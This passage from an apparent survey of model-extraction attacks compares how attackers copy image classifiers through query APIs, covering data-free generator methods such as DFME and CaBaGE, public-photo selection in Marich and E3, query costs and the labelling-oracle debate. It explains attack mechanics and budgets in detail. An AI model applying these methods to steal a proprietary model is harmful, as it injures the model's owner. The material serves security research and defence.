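The traffic-sign result was the most convincing case of copying with outside images, but in this experiment the loss rises from 3 points to 37. A difference in architecture is probably not the main reason. When the attacker used VGG16, another pretrained network, the copies of the pretrained victims lost only about 5 points more, and the copies of the other two improved slightly. But the victims trained from scratch also differed in size and training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

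Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) make a more recent comparison in *StolenLoRA* and measure the mismatch. Their victims are vision transformers adapted with LoRA, which freezes a public model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They ran Knockoff Nets with 10,000 queries from a pool of three million captioned web images. One copy started from the same public model as the victim, and the other from a different one.

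The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the query images are from the victim's training images. A standard network converts both sets of images into features, and the FID compares the mean and spread of those features. It is 0 when both sets have the same mean and spread.

| Victim's task | FID of the queries | Victim | Copy, same start | Copy, different start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
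| 256 kinds of object | 8.9 | 94.5% | 85.7% | 41.3% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 22.0 | 85.5% | 79.2% | 41.8% |
| 101 dishes | 50.0 | 91.1% | 82.5% | 14.5% |
| 200 bird species | 51.4 | 88.1% | 71.0% | 6.8% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 55.8 | 98.7% | 76.2% | 14.2% |

Copies that started from the same point as their victims all kept at least 77% of the victims' accuracy, and the distance between the queries and the domain did not predict the loss well. The queries for dishes and birds were about equally far from their domains, but the copy kept 91% of the victim's accuracy on dishes and 81% on birds. Copies that started from a different point kept less than half of the victim's accuracy on the two nearer domains and less than a sixth on the three farther ones.

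Mismatch explains only part of that second loss. When Wang and colleagues queried the bird classifier with generated bird pictures, whose FID was only 2.1, the copy that started from a different public model reached only 45.7% with the same number of queries, or 50.1% with a more elaborate method of choosing queries and training the copy. That public model was evidently a worse basis for recognising birds, whatever the attacker sent. But the rise from 6.8% to at least 45.7% suggests that closely matched queries matter a great deal to an attacker who can't start from the victim's own base model.

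Of the 47 papers on attacking image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, only 7 state whether the victim was pretrained, and 18 state whether the copy was. When a paper omits this information, a small loss in accuracy may be due as much to pretrained weights shared by the two models as to the victim's answers.

### How far outside the domain the benchmark queries really are

Some of the smallest losses come from query sets that are fairly similar to the victim model's training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, but both are subsets of the TinyImages collection and consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. CIFAR-100 also includes wolves and buses, which look rather like the dogs and trucks of CIFAR-10. The 93.5% that Truong and colleagues obtained with CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker would do with images from another source.

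ImageNet raises a similar doubt because it shares many classes with some of the victims' datasets, such as Caltech. Frank and Davis tested the effect of this overlap by splitting ImageNet into the classes it shares with the victim and all the others. For CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the shared classes reached 94.8% accuracy and one trained on the others reached 94.7%, so overlap made almost no difference. For pet breeds, the figures were 90.7% and 85.0%. This gap probably understates the effect of overlap, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and many of those missing from the pet dataset presumably remained among the "other" classes. Food photographs gave only 60.9%, but they are also less varied than ImageNet.

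Other researchers also use the label "outside the domain" loosely. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some researchers remove shared classes or images from the attacker's set, while others leave them in and report the overlap. They counted both as attacks with outside images because more than half of the images in every case were from outside. They recommend that researchers check for unintended overlap and consider removing it.

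The choice of victim models biases the results in the same direction. In their review, 38 of the 47 papers attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers and only 8 attacked CIFAR-100. All but two papers used CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or Fashion-MNIST. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks with ten broad classes, where mismatched queries tend to reduce the attacker's accuracy least.

The attacker lost much more accuracy on a more specialised task. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes an attack on a model that sorts pathology images into nine tissue types. The queries were everyday photographs and microscope images of a different kind. The victim's accuracy was 85.7%. The copies reached between 35% and 40%, though the exact figures are uncertain because the survey's table and text differ. That is well above random guessing but less than half the victim's accuracy.

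## How many queries does an attacker without domain data need?

An attacker who has no suitable photographs can train a second network, a generator, to turn lists of random numbers into query images. In data-free extraction, the generator usually starts with random weights, so its first images are noise. It then learns to produce images for which the victim and the copy give different outputs, while the copy learns to match the victim's outputs on those same images. The copy learns little from images that both models already classify alike, and training the generator this way steers the queries towards images the copy still gets wrong.

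Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2020: Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong and colleagues, whose attack has the name DFME. In DFME, the disagreement on an image x is

$$D(x)=\sum_i |v_i(x)-s_i(x)|,$$

where v_i and s_i are the scores that the victim and the copy give to class i before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The copy g and the generator G pull this quantity in opposite directions:

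$$\min_{g}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big]$$

Here z is the list of random numbers, and the expectation is the average over many such lists. In practice, the program alternates between updating G to raise D and updating g to lower D.

An API returns probabilities, but as with the linear classifier, their logarithms differ from the scores only by a constant shared by all classes. Subtracting the average log probability removes this constant and leaves each score minus the average score. Truong and colleagues found that the average score was almost zero in three different networks, so the subtraction approximately recovers the original scores. Without this correction, their CIFAR-10 copy reached 73.2% accuracy instead of 88.1%.

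### Why training the generator uses up queries

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of D, which gives the change in disagreement for a small change in each pixel. The attacker can compute the copy's share of this directly. The victim's share is hidden behind the API, so the attacker estimates it by sending an image, changing it slightly and sending it again:

$$\nabla D(x)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d\,\frac{D(x+\epsilon u_j)-D(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_j$$

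Each u_j is a random direction in which all the pixels change at once, ε is the step size (0.001 in DFME), d is the number of pixel values, and m is the number of directions tried. The method needs soft labels because a step this small will almost never change the victim's top class.

A generator has millions of parameters, and estimating a slope for each would take too many queries. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate slopes only for the values that make up the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072. Because the attacker owns the generator, they can calculate how its parameters affect those values without further queries.

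Measuring even 3,072 slopes one by one takes many queries. Each image would need 3,073, one for the original and one for each altered value. DFME updates the generator on 256 images at a time, so a single update would take 786,688 queries. A budget of 20 million queries would allow 25 updates.

Using random directions reduces this to m + 1 queries per image. With m = 1, a generator update takes 512 queries. DFME then updates the copy five times, which takes another 1,280. A full round therefore takes 1,792 queries, and 20 million queries are enough for about 11,000 rounds. The share of queries that train the copy is 5/(5 + m + 1), which is 71% for m = 1 and 31% for m = 10.

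Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they estimated the gradient from one random direction, and 20 million when they used ten. One direction among 3,072 dimensions gives a very poor estimate, but the attack needed only a step that increased the disagreement between the copy and the original model. When they reversed the step's sign at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

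With m = 1, the estimates therefore account for only 5.7 million of the 20 million queries. The other 14.3 million are used to train the copy, although the victim learned from 50,000 photographs. Generated images are evidently much less instructive than real ones, especially early on. According to *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), getting the first sensible images takes almost a million queries. *DiMEx* tries to avoid this slow start by using a pretrained image generator.

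### What the first attacks achieved

DFME used 20 million queries to train a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 88.1% accuracy, 0.92 of the victim's 95.5%. Another 10 million queries raised this to 89.9%. For the house-number classifier, which an attacker can copy fairly well even by querying it with noise, two million queries gave 95.2%, or 0.99 of the victim's accuracy. *MAZE* reports 0.91 to 0.99 of the victim's accuracy on four tasks, including CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When 100 of the victim's training images were used to guide the generator, the attack needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

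Twenty million queries is 400 for each image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that attacks needing so many queries for tiny images would work against models of complex, high-resolution ones. They also cite a survey of deployed AI systems, most of which could not be queried from outside. Some allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, although "unlimited" was the second most common answer. An attacker who pays per query would also have to compare the price of 20 million queries with the cost of training a model without extraction.

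### Attacks that leave the victim out of the generator's training

Later attacks avoid estimating the victim's gradient. DisGUIDE, published in 2023, trains two copies of the victim and trains a generator to produce images on which they disagree. If the copies give different answers, at least one must differ from the victim, so the image is worth sending. The attacker owns both copies and can compute their gradients exactly, so updating the generator takes no queries. Because the attack doesn't need the victim's gradient, it is also possible when the victim returns only hard labels. DisGUIDE also stores old queries with their answers and trains the copies on them again.

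*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended DisGUIDE with eight generators instead of one and a filter that sends the victim a more even mixture of classes. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 94.4% accuracy with 20 million queries and soft labels, and 89.3% with 8 million queries and hard labels. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 10 million queries gave 76.0% with soft labels, against the victim's 77.5%, but only 64.5% with hard labels. So an attacker with no images can nearly match the accuracy of a classifier of small photographs, given soft labels and millions of queries.

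Copies made with fewer queries were far worse. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's two CIFAR-10 copies reached 26% and 33% accuracy, while their victim models scored 94% and 85%. On the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, copies reached at most 15% even with 2 million queries.

One apparent exception depended on a counting error. IDEAL, another data-free attack from 2023, reported good copies with similarly small budgets, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* repeats the claim that it needs only one query per generated image. Rosenthal and colleagues found that IDEAL's published code sends altered versions of the same image and counts them as one query. For CIFAR-10, the code can shift an image to nine horizontal and nine vertical positions and can also mirror it, giving 162 possible versions (9 × 9 × 2). When the researchers removed the alterations and kept the budget at 250,000 queries, IDEAL's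 copies reached only 20% and 26%.

### Choosing public photographs instead

An attacker who has public photographs can use far fewer queries, but must choose which photographs to send. Karmakar and Basu's attack, Marich, needs only hard labels. It first sends the victim a random sample and trains a copy on the labels. In each later round, it sends only those remaining photographs that pass three successive filters. The first keeps the photographs on which the copy is least certain, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The second groups these by how their entropy would change if the pixels changed, and keeps a varied selection. The third keeps those most similar to the earlier queries on which the copy and the victim disagreed most.

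According to the paper's summary, the copies reach roughly 60% to 95% of the victim's accuracy with about 1,000 to 8,500 queries. The two ends of this range come from very different victims. The 95% is for a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, which the attack queried 959 times with CIFAR-10 photographs. Since a digit image has 784 pixels, exact soft labels for 785 suitable queries would be enough to solve for this model. The 95% figure is also doubtful, because the text gives the copy's accuracy as 86.83%, but the results table gives 81.06%, which is 89% of the victim's accuracy, and lists 86.83% for a different attack.

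The lower end is more informative about image classifiers. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 91.8% accuracy, 8,429 ImageNet photographs selected by Marich produced a copy with 56.1% accuracy, or 61% of the victim's. Random selection produced a copy with 40.7%, so Marich's filters helped considerably. But when Karmakar and Basu used a pretrained ResNet-18 as the copy, the choice of photographs hardly mattered. Marich reached 71.7% and random selection 70.5%.

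Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, choose the photographs before sending any queries. Their attack, E3, uses a language model to convert class names into vectors, and scores each ImageNet class i by how similar its name is to the names of the victim's classes:

$$s_i=\sum_j \cos\big(e(O_i),\,e(T_j)\big)$$

O_i is the name of the ImageNet class, T_j runs over the names of the victim's classes, and e turns a name into a vector. The attacker uses more photographs from ImageNet classes with higher scores. With 100,000 of these photographs, a copy of a CIFAR-10 victim reached 94.37% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.97%. For CIFAR-100, the copy reached 72.3%, compared with the victim's 77.3%.

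E3 needs the names of the victim's classes, which an API reveals if it returns labels like "moderate" but not if it returns "class 3". The names mattered little on CIFAR-10, where choosing images by class name gained only 0.37 percentage points over drawing from ImageNet at random and 1.22 points over using CIFAR-100. But ImageNet suits this victim unusually well. For a task less similar to ImageNet, the names might matter more, or its photographs might not be enough.

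Much of E3's success must therefore come from how it trains the copy. A modern classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which leaves the copy little to learn from the others. E3 evens out the victim's probabilities with a temperature τ:

$$p_i^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

With τ = 10, for example, probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% become about 44%, 29% and 26%. The order is the same, but differences between the unlikely classes now affect training. Zhu and colleagues prove that this adjustment needs only the probabilities, not the victim's raw scores as researchers had assumed, because the missing constant cancels in the softmax.

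E3 also trains the copy on small random crops for most of the run, but it queries the victim only once per photograph, using the full image. Unlike Frank and Davis, Zhu and colleagues reuse the victim's original output for every altered image. The small crops mainly saved computing time, since the CIFAR-10 copy still reached 94.2% without them.

### Why one attack scores both 88% and 41%

Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% for DFME with 20 million queries. Zhu and colleagues also ran DFME with 20 million queries, but their copy reached 40.6%, or 31.2% against a larger victim. Based on these results, they describe E3 as more than 50 points better with 0.5% of the queries.

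A third group, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), got a result in between. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, they gave DFME 30 million queries and obtained 59.1% accuracy, compared with 89.9% in the original paper. They also show that the copy's accuracy can vary widely within a single run of this kind of attack. Whenever the generator changes, the copy has to learn from a different kind of image, and its accuracy on real photographs can fall. When they ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without domain images cannot measure this accuracy and so cannot pick the better copy.

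Their own attack, MetaDFME, makes the images change more gradually. In each round, it trains a temporary version of the generator, uses that version to generate the queries, then moves the permanent generator part of the way towards the temporary one. With 10 million hard labels, the copy reached 85.2% accuracy, against 81.8% for DisGUIDE, and its accuracy varied less during the attack.

In their rerun, however, DFME's accuracy averaged 57% over the last quarter of the attack and varied little, so stopping at an unlucky moment does not explain the low figure. The attack's settings are a more likely cause. Truong and colleagues warned that accuracy could be sensitive to them, and their query totals leave out tuning. Another possible cause is the range of the pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that DisGUIDE had scaled the victim's training images to the range from −1 to 1, the same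 range as the generator's output. A real attacker would rarely know the victim's range, so Nguyen and colleagues dropped the scaling in all their experiments. A mismatch between the two ranges could weaken any attack that generates images, but nobody has shown that it caused the low DFME scores.

Like DFME, *MAZE* did worse when other researchers ran it. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it from its description, without the original code, and reached 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than half of the victim's. The original results show what these attacks can do with good settings. An attacker who has no domain images for tuning may get results closer to the lower figures, unless someone has published settings that carry over to the new victim. Rosenthal and colleagues kept most of CaBaGE's settings the same across seven datasets, which suggests that settings can carry over, but they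 caution that theirs may fail on other datasets.

The first of Oliynyk and colleagues' two rules for reading such numbers is to compare attacks only if they assume the same knowledge: the same kind of images, the same kind of labels, and the same information about the victim's architecture. E3 has more than a million real photographs to choose from and DFME has none, so the claim that E3 needs 0.5% of the queries mostly reflects how much public photographs help an attacker. A fairer comparison is with Marich, which also selects public photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Marich reached 90.7% with the same number of queries (100,000), so E3's advantage was under 4 points.

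The second rule is to separate the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. DFME's budget is 20 million queries, but the attack passed 85% after 10 million. The safest comparisons are within one paper, against the same victim. Across papers, the evidence supports a rough ordering for CIFAR-10: around ten thousand well-chosen public photographs give a mediocre copy, a hundred thousand give a very good one, and getting a copy that good with generated images takes millions of queries.

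The table lists the main results. "No images" means that the attacker starts without any pictures or any pretrained generator.

| Method, and who ran it | Victim's task | What the attacker has | Queries | Victim's accuracy → copy's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME, Truong and colleagues | House numbers | No images; soft labels | 2 million | 96.2% → 95.2% |
| DFME, Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No images; soft labels | 20 million | 95.5% → 88.1% |
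| DFME, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No images; soft labels | 20 million | 95.0% → 40.6% |
| DFME, Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No images; soft labels | 30 million | 95.6% → 59.1% |
| MAZE, Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No images; soft labels | 20 million | 95.5% → 45.6% |
| MetaDFME, Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No images; hard labels | 10 million | 95.6% → 85.2% |
| CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | No images; soft labels | 10 million | 77.5% → 76.0% |
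| CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | No images; hard labels | 10 million | 77.5% → 64.5% |
| Marich, Karmakar and Basu | Handwritten digits (logistic regression) | CIFAR-10 photographs; hard labels | 959 | 90.8% → 81.1% |
| Marich, Karmakar and Basu | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs; hard labels | 8,429 | 91.8% → 56.1% |
| Marich with a pretrained copy, Karmakar and Basu | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs; hard labels | 8,429 | 91.8% → 71.7% |
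| E3, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs; class names; soft labels | 100,000 | 95.0% → 94.4% |
| E3, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet photographs; class names; soft labels | 100,000 | 77.3% → 72.3% |

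## Is the attacker's own domain data what makes extraction work?

*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Shafran and colleagues, makes the strongest case for keeping training images private, even if 100,000 public photographs are enough for a near-perfect copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Papers on extraction commonly claim or assume that the attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling data. Shafran and colleagues tested this and found that attackers often do not save both, because current attacks implicitly rely on images from the victim's own domain.

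### What a share of the training data is worth

The victim in the main experiments classifies CIFAR-10 images with 95.54% accuracy. The attacker holds a share of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sends them to the victim, and fills the rest of the query budget with other images. Varying the share shows how much each kind of image contributes.

The copy reached 79.21% accuracy when trained on only 10% of the victim's training images, and 92.09% when trained on only 50%. Adding other images helped greatly when the attacker had just 1% of the training set (500 images). At 50%, other images added at most 1.4%, but the copy was already within 3.5 points of the victim, so the best gain closed more than a third of the remaining gap.

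Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to domain data matters more than any other factor, including how the attacker chooses queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing image sources at equal query budgets. Their victim model, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, had 93.6% accuracy and returned only hard labels. The copies were ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The image sources included CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different distribution, and pictures of those classes generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows the copies' accuracy.

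| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

For training the copy, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images were about as useful as 45,000 from CINIC-10, and 1,000 were more useful than 45,000 generated images. Selecting images carefully made less difference than changing their source. Active learning, which ranks images by how much their labels should improve the copy, raised accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5% with 10,000 generated images, while 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images gave 92.0%.

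Domain images can help even if the attacker never sends them to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker all the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels, but allowed only 250 queries. A copy trained only on the 250 queried images and the victim's outputs for them reached 53.35% accuracy. A second copy, trained with MixMatch, which also predicts labels for the remaining images and trains on those predictions, reached 87.98%, against the victim's 95.75%. Both copies used 250 queries, so the gain of almost 35 points came from the unlabelled images and how MixMatch uses them.

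### Why the victim may be no more than a labelling service

An attacker with domain images still needs labels for them. To test whether the victim provides anything beyond labels, Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same domain images using the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, or the dataset's true labels. With enough domain data, copies trained on the victim's labels did no better than copies trained on the true labels. In that case the victim was only a "labeling oracle", and paid annotators could have supplied the labels just as well.

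*D-ADD* also argues, from the defender's side, that anyone with enough samples from the training distribution has no need to extract a model, because they could train a comparable one by other means.

The experiment's design makes this result likely, because the attacker's domain images come from the victim's own training set, and a deep network usually classifies its training images almost perfectly. The victim's hard labels for these images are therefore nearly identical to the true labels, and its soft labels give most of the probability to the right class. The victim would be less certain about new images from the same domain, so the copy might learn more from its soft labels, though some of the victim's answers would also be wrong.

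Soft labels did help when the attacker held only 1% of the training data, according to an appendix to the paper. A better training method may also make them more useful. With E3, which evens out the victim's probabilities, Zhu and colleagues used 50,000 domain images to train a copy that reached 95.5% accuracy, half a percentage point above a victim of the same architecture. Training on the victim's answers may therefore produce a slightly more accurate model than training on true labels, but an attacker who already has 50,000 domain images would have little reason to extract a model for such a small gain.

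Shafran and colleagues also argue that researchers misjudge extraction because of how they evaluate it. Papers usually compare the copy's accuracy with the victim's. For a thief, the more relevant figure is the gain from having access to the victim at all:

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{copy}} - a_{\text{alone}}$$

Here a_copy is the accuracy of the copy, and a_alone is the accuracy of the best model the attacker could have trained without the victim. An attacker with half of CIFAR-10 gets a copy that is 92% accurate, but could train a model about as accurate by paying annotators to label the same images. The gain is therefore close to zero, and the attacker saves only the annotators' fee.

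### A victim that misleads outsiders

The remaining case is an attacker who has no domain data and hopes to make up for it with many queries to the victim model. Shafran and colleagues' chart example suggests this might fail because queries from outside the domain may reveal nothing about the rule inside it.

To show that an image classifier can behave like this, they built a hybrid victim that answers CIFAR-10 queries normally but gives plausible false answers to images from elsewhere. The false answers have to be plausible because an attacker could discard obviously meaningless ones, such as an equal probability for every class. Images from outside the domain were of little use against this victim, and the quality of the copy depended on how much domain data the attacker had.

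Shafran and colleagues use the hybrid victim to show that a classifier can be good at its task without revealing anything useful outside it, not as a defence. The hybrid design lowers the victim's accuracy, presumably because the model sometimes treats a genuine CIFAR-10 image as foreign, though providers could deploy filters that work on the same principle. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot succeed with both little data and few queries, because the attacker has to obtain domain data if the victim's answers outside its task are uninformative, and has to make a great many queries if those answers are informative but follow complicated rules.

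### When queries cost more than labels

Suppose an attacker already has the images and wants labels for them. Let L be the cost of having people label the images, Q the number of queries and p the price of each. Extraction is cheaper only if

$$Q\,p < L.$$

Shafran and colleagues set L to $2,400, Amazon's price for labelling CIFAR-10. DFME takes 20 million queries, so it costs less than labelling only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attack that needs only 3,000 queries would break even at $0.80 per query.

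Three attacks that produced CIFAR-10 copies with about 88% accuracy show that the result depends strongly on what the attacker starts with. The last column gives the price per query at which each attack would cost $2,400.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Break-even price per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images (Jagielski and colleagues) | 250 | 88.0% | $9.60 |
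| 100,000 ImageNet photographs (*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*) | 100,000 | 88.2% | $0.024 |
| No images (Truong and colleagues) | 20 million | 88.1% | $0.00012 |

The query counts in the table are only roughly comparable because the networks and training methods differ, but they are orders of magnitude apart. At a tenth of a cent per query, the three attacks would cost 25 cents, $100 and $20,000.

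The first row overstates what the attacker would be willing to pay. Someone who needs only 250 labels doesn't have to pay people to label 50,000 images. Amazon's price works out at less than 5 cents per image, so 250 labels would cost less than $12.50. Similarly, 3,000 queries at $0.80 each cost as much as labelling the whole dataset, but people could label 3,000 images for less than $150. If training on the victim's answers works no better than training on true labels, an attacker with domain images should never pay more per query than an annotator charges per image. This makes Shafran and colleagues' argument stronger than their figures suggest, since any method that needs fewer labels also reduces how much the attacker can save by querying the victim.

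For attackers who have no domain images, on the other hand, comparing the queries with the cost of labels alone is too pessimistic. They also avoid the cost of collecting the images, D, so extraction can pay as long as

$$Q\,p + C < D + L,$$

where C is any extra cost of the attack, such as longer training. For CIFAR-10, D is almost zero, so the choice of dataset makes data-free extraction look especially wasteful. If collecting the images for some rare disease cost $1 million, 20 million queries would be worth up to 5 cents each, even before counting the labels and ignoring C. This assumes that the attack would work as well on the rare disease as on CIFAR-10. The poor copies of classifiers with 200 classes give little reason to expect that.

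Both sides of the inequality are hard to estimate for a real model. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers on attacks against public APIs report the cost of the queries but leave out the cost of training the copy and finding a suitable architecture and settings. As far as they know, the cost of creating a model from scratch is still an open question.

### Why an ordinary victim still helps outsiders

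The claim that an attacker cannot reduce both the data and the queries it needs holds only if the victim's answers to images outside its domain are uninformative or very complicated. The hybrid victim meets this condition because its designers built it to. An ordinary classifier uses the same weights for every image, so it has no separate set of false answers for images outside its domain.

The experiments with unmodified victims support this reply. Truong and colleagues came within 2 points of a CIFAR-10 victim using CIFAR-100 photographs. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote their paper partly in answer to Shafran and colleagues, came within 1 point using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, or two queries for each image in the victim's training set. Their attacker had no CIFAR-10 images and did not need millions of queries. Shafran and colleagues themselves report in an appendix that ImageNet queries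 help.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Shafran and colleagues mostly measured how much outside images help an attacker who already has domain images. Experiments with proxy datasets measure how well outside images work alone. If the copy learns many of the same things from both kinds of image, outside images will add little when the attacker has many domain images but will still be a good substitute when the attacker has none. Shafran and colleagues' attacker with 1% of the training data was the closest to having no domain images, and outside images helped that attacker greatly.

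How well outside images substitute for domain images depends on the victim's task and on the images, as the poor CIFAR-10 copy made with house-number pictures showed. It also depends on what the API returns. *Attackers Can Do Better* reviews published results, including two versions of the attack that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* ran on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 ImageNet images. The copy reached 88.2% with soft labels but only 53.6% with hard labels. A later attack in the same review reached 83.1% with hard labels and 30,000 outside images. Hard labels did little harm to attackers with domain images, who reached 95.3% with 45,000 queries. An attacker with pictures of frogs needs only the label "frog", but one with other pictures relies on the small probabilities that a hard label leaves out.

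Measuring the gain instead of the copy's accuracy also weakens some of the evidence against data restriction. ImageNet contains many labelled photographs of animals and vehicles, so an attacker who has it could train a reasonable classifier for the CIFAR-10 classes without querying the victim. A copy with 94% accuracy shows that outside images can transfer what the victim has learned, but the attacker may have been able to reach much of that accuracy without the victim.

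Traffic signs are a better test, because ImageNet shares none of the 43 classes. Even a copy of the traffic-sign classifier that was trained from scratch reached 54.5% accuracy, while random guessing would give about 2%. Pretraining may have supplied useful features, but it could not have taught a copy which sign belongs to which class. The copy learned that from the victim's predictions on photographs of other things. So an attacker without any domain data gained a great deal from the victim, although the copy with 54.5% accuracy was too inaccurate to sell.

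Some tasks need so little domain data that restricting access to it gives almost no protection. In another appendix, Shafran and colleagues report that an attacker with 5% of the house-number images could easily copy the classifier. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 house-number images, also about 5% of the training set, and reached 94.25% accuracy by ordinary training on the victim's outputs. With MixMatch, which also trained on the rest of the images without labels, they reached 95.82% with 250 queries, compared with the victim's 97.36%. By the labelling-oracle argument, though, anyone with that many house-number images could pay for labels instead of querying the victim.

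### When the labels are worth stealing

If the labelling-oracle argument is right, extraction saves the attacker only the price of labels, but that price is high for some tasks, so extraction can still harm the owner. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception because its labels are expensive. The specialists who annotated the 1,500 lung studies spent an average of 3.3 minutes on each. If their time cost $100 an hour, each study would cost $5.50 to label, more than a hundred times as much as a CIFAR-10 image. A hospital group with a large archive of unlabelled scans could save a lot of money by labelling them with someone else's model, and restricting access to that model's training data would not prevent this.

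A labelling oracle can also be valuable because its outputs carry information that the available labels lack. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram images that the attacker could not obtain. The attacker had the public ImageNet photographs and wanted a better ImageNet classifier than the dataset's own labels would give. Using 10% of the photographs, about 130,000, they trained one network on ImageNet's labels and another on the victim's outputs. They also trained both networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, which requires no labels, so they could use the other 90% of the photographs. The network trained on the victim's outputs reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the one trained on ImageNet's labels.

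This attacker had domain images and free, correct labels, but the victim still added 2 points. That gain came from a billion images that human annotators had never seen, so they could not have supplied it. In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the victim had learned from the same labels that the attacker could buy, so it had little to add.

The victim's answers gave less of an advantage when the attacker used all of ImageNet. For the larger of two copies, Jagielski and colleagues also measured how often the correct class was among the copy's five most probable classes. Without the rotation task, the victim's answers raised this figure by 1.3 points when the copy learned from 10% of the photographs and by 0.6 points when it learned from all of them. These answers helped most when the attacker had some domain images but not many, which fits Shafran and colleagues' finding that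 soft labels helped at 1% of the data.

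## Do public pretrained models and image generators make up for missing data?

An attacker without domain images can still download a network pretrained on millions of photographs. The copy then starts with most of the visual features it needs, and the attacker uses the victim model mainly to place the boundaries between classes.

In the simplest case, the victim's owner also started from a public network, froze it, and trained only a new last layer. An attacker who guesses which network the owner used can compute its features and then recover the last layer with the exact method for linear classifiers. For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer with 1,024 features, the attacker needs soft labels for 1,025 suitable queries. If the API returns only hard labels or the attacker picks a different public network, the attacker has to train an approximation instead.

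### Copying a victim built on a public model

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) measured how good that approximation is. The attacker sent the victim model 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, received hard labels, and trained only the last layer of a ViT-L/16. The victims in the table also had only their last layer trained. Some used ViT-L/16, which was pretrained on 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and others used the much smaller ResNet-18, which was pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ordinary ImageNet.

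| Victim's task | Victim's base model | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 83.0% | 73.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.5% | 94.28% |
| 67 indoor scenes | ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 36.9% | 40.22% |
| 67 indoor scenes | ViT-L/16 | 87.4% | 59.0% | 60.52% |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 47.4% | 46.23% |
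| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | ViT-L/16 | 94.1% | 62.8% | 62.94% |

On every task, the copy agreed more often with the more accurate victim. Raj and Varma explain this by plotting the features. ViT-L/16 separates CIFAR-10 images into distinct clusters before any training on CIFAR-10, so its last layer has little more to learn, and an attacker with equally good features can place the boundaries roughly and still be right. ResNet-18's clusters overlap, so its last layer has to place boundaries through them, and a small error in the copy's boundary changes many answers.

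Part of the effect is simple arithmetic, though. Two models can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so

$$\text{agreement}\;\ge\; a_f + a_g - 1,$$

where a_f and a_g are the accuracies of the victim and the copy. For the ViT-L/16 victim on CIFAR-10, this gives at least 92.1%, whether or not the copy learned any of the victim's peculiarities. The measured 94.28% is only 2 points higher. For the ResNet-18 victim the minimum is 63.7%, because that victim makes many more mistakes for the copy to miss.

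The ResNet-18 victim was not safe from theft. The copy was 2 points more accurate than the victim because it had better features, even though it learned from the victim's imperfect labels. Its low agreement with the victim would be a problem for an attacker preparing adversarial examples, but not for one who wants to sell a classifier.

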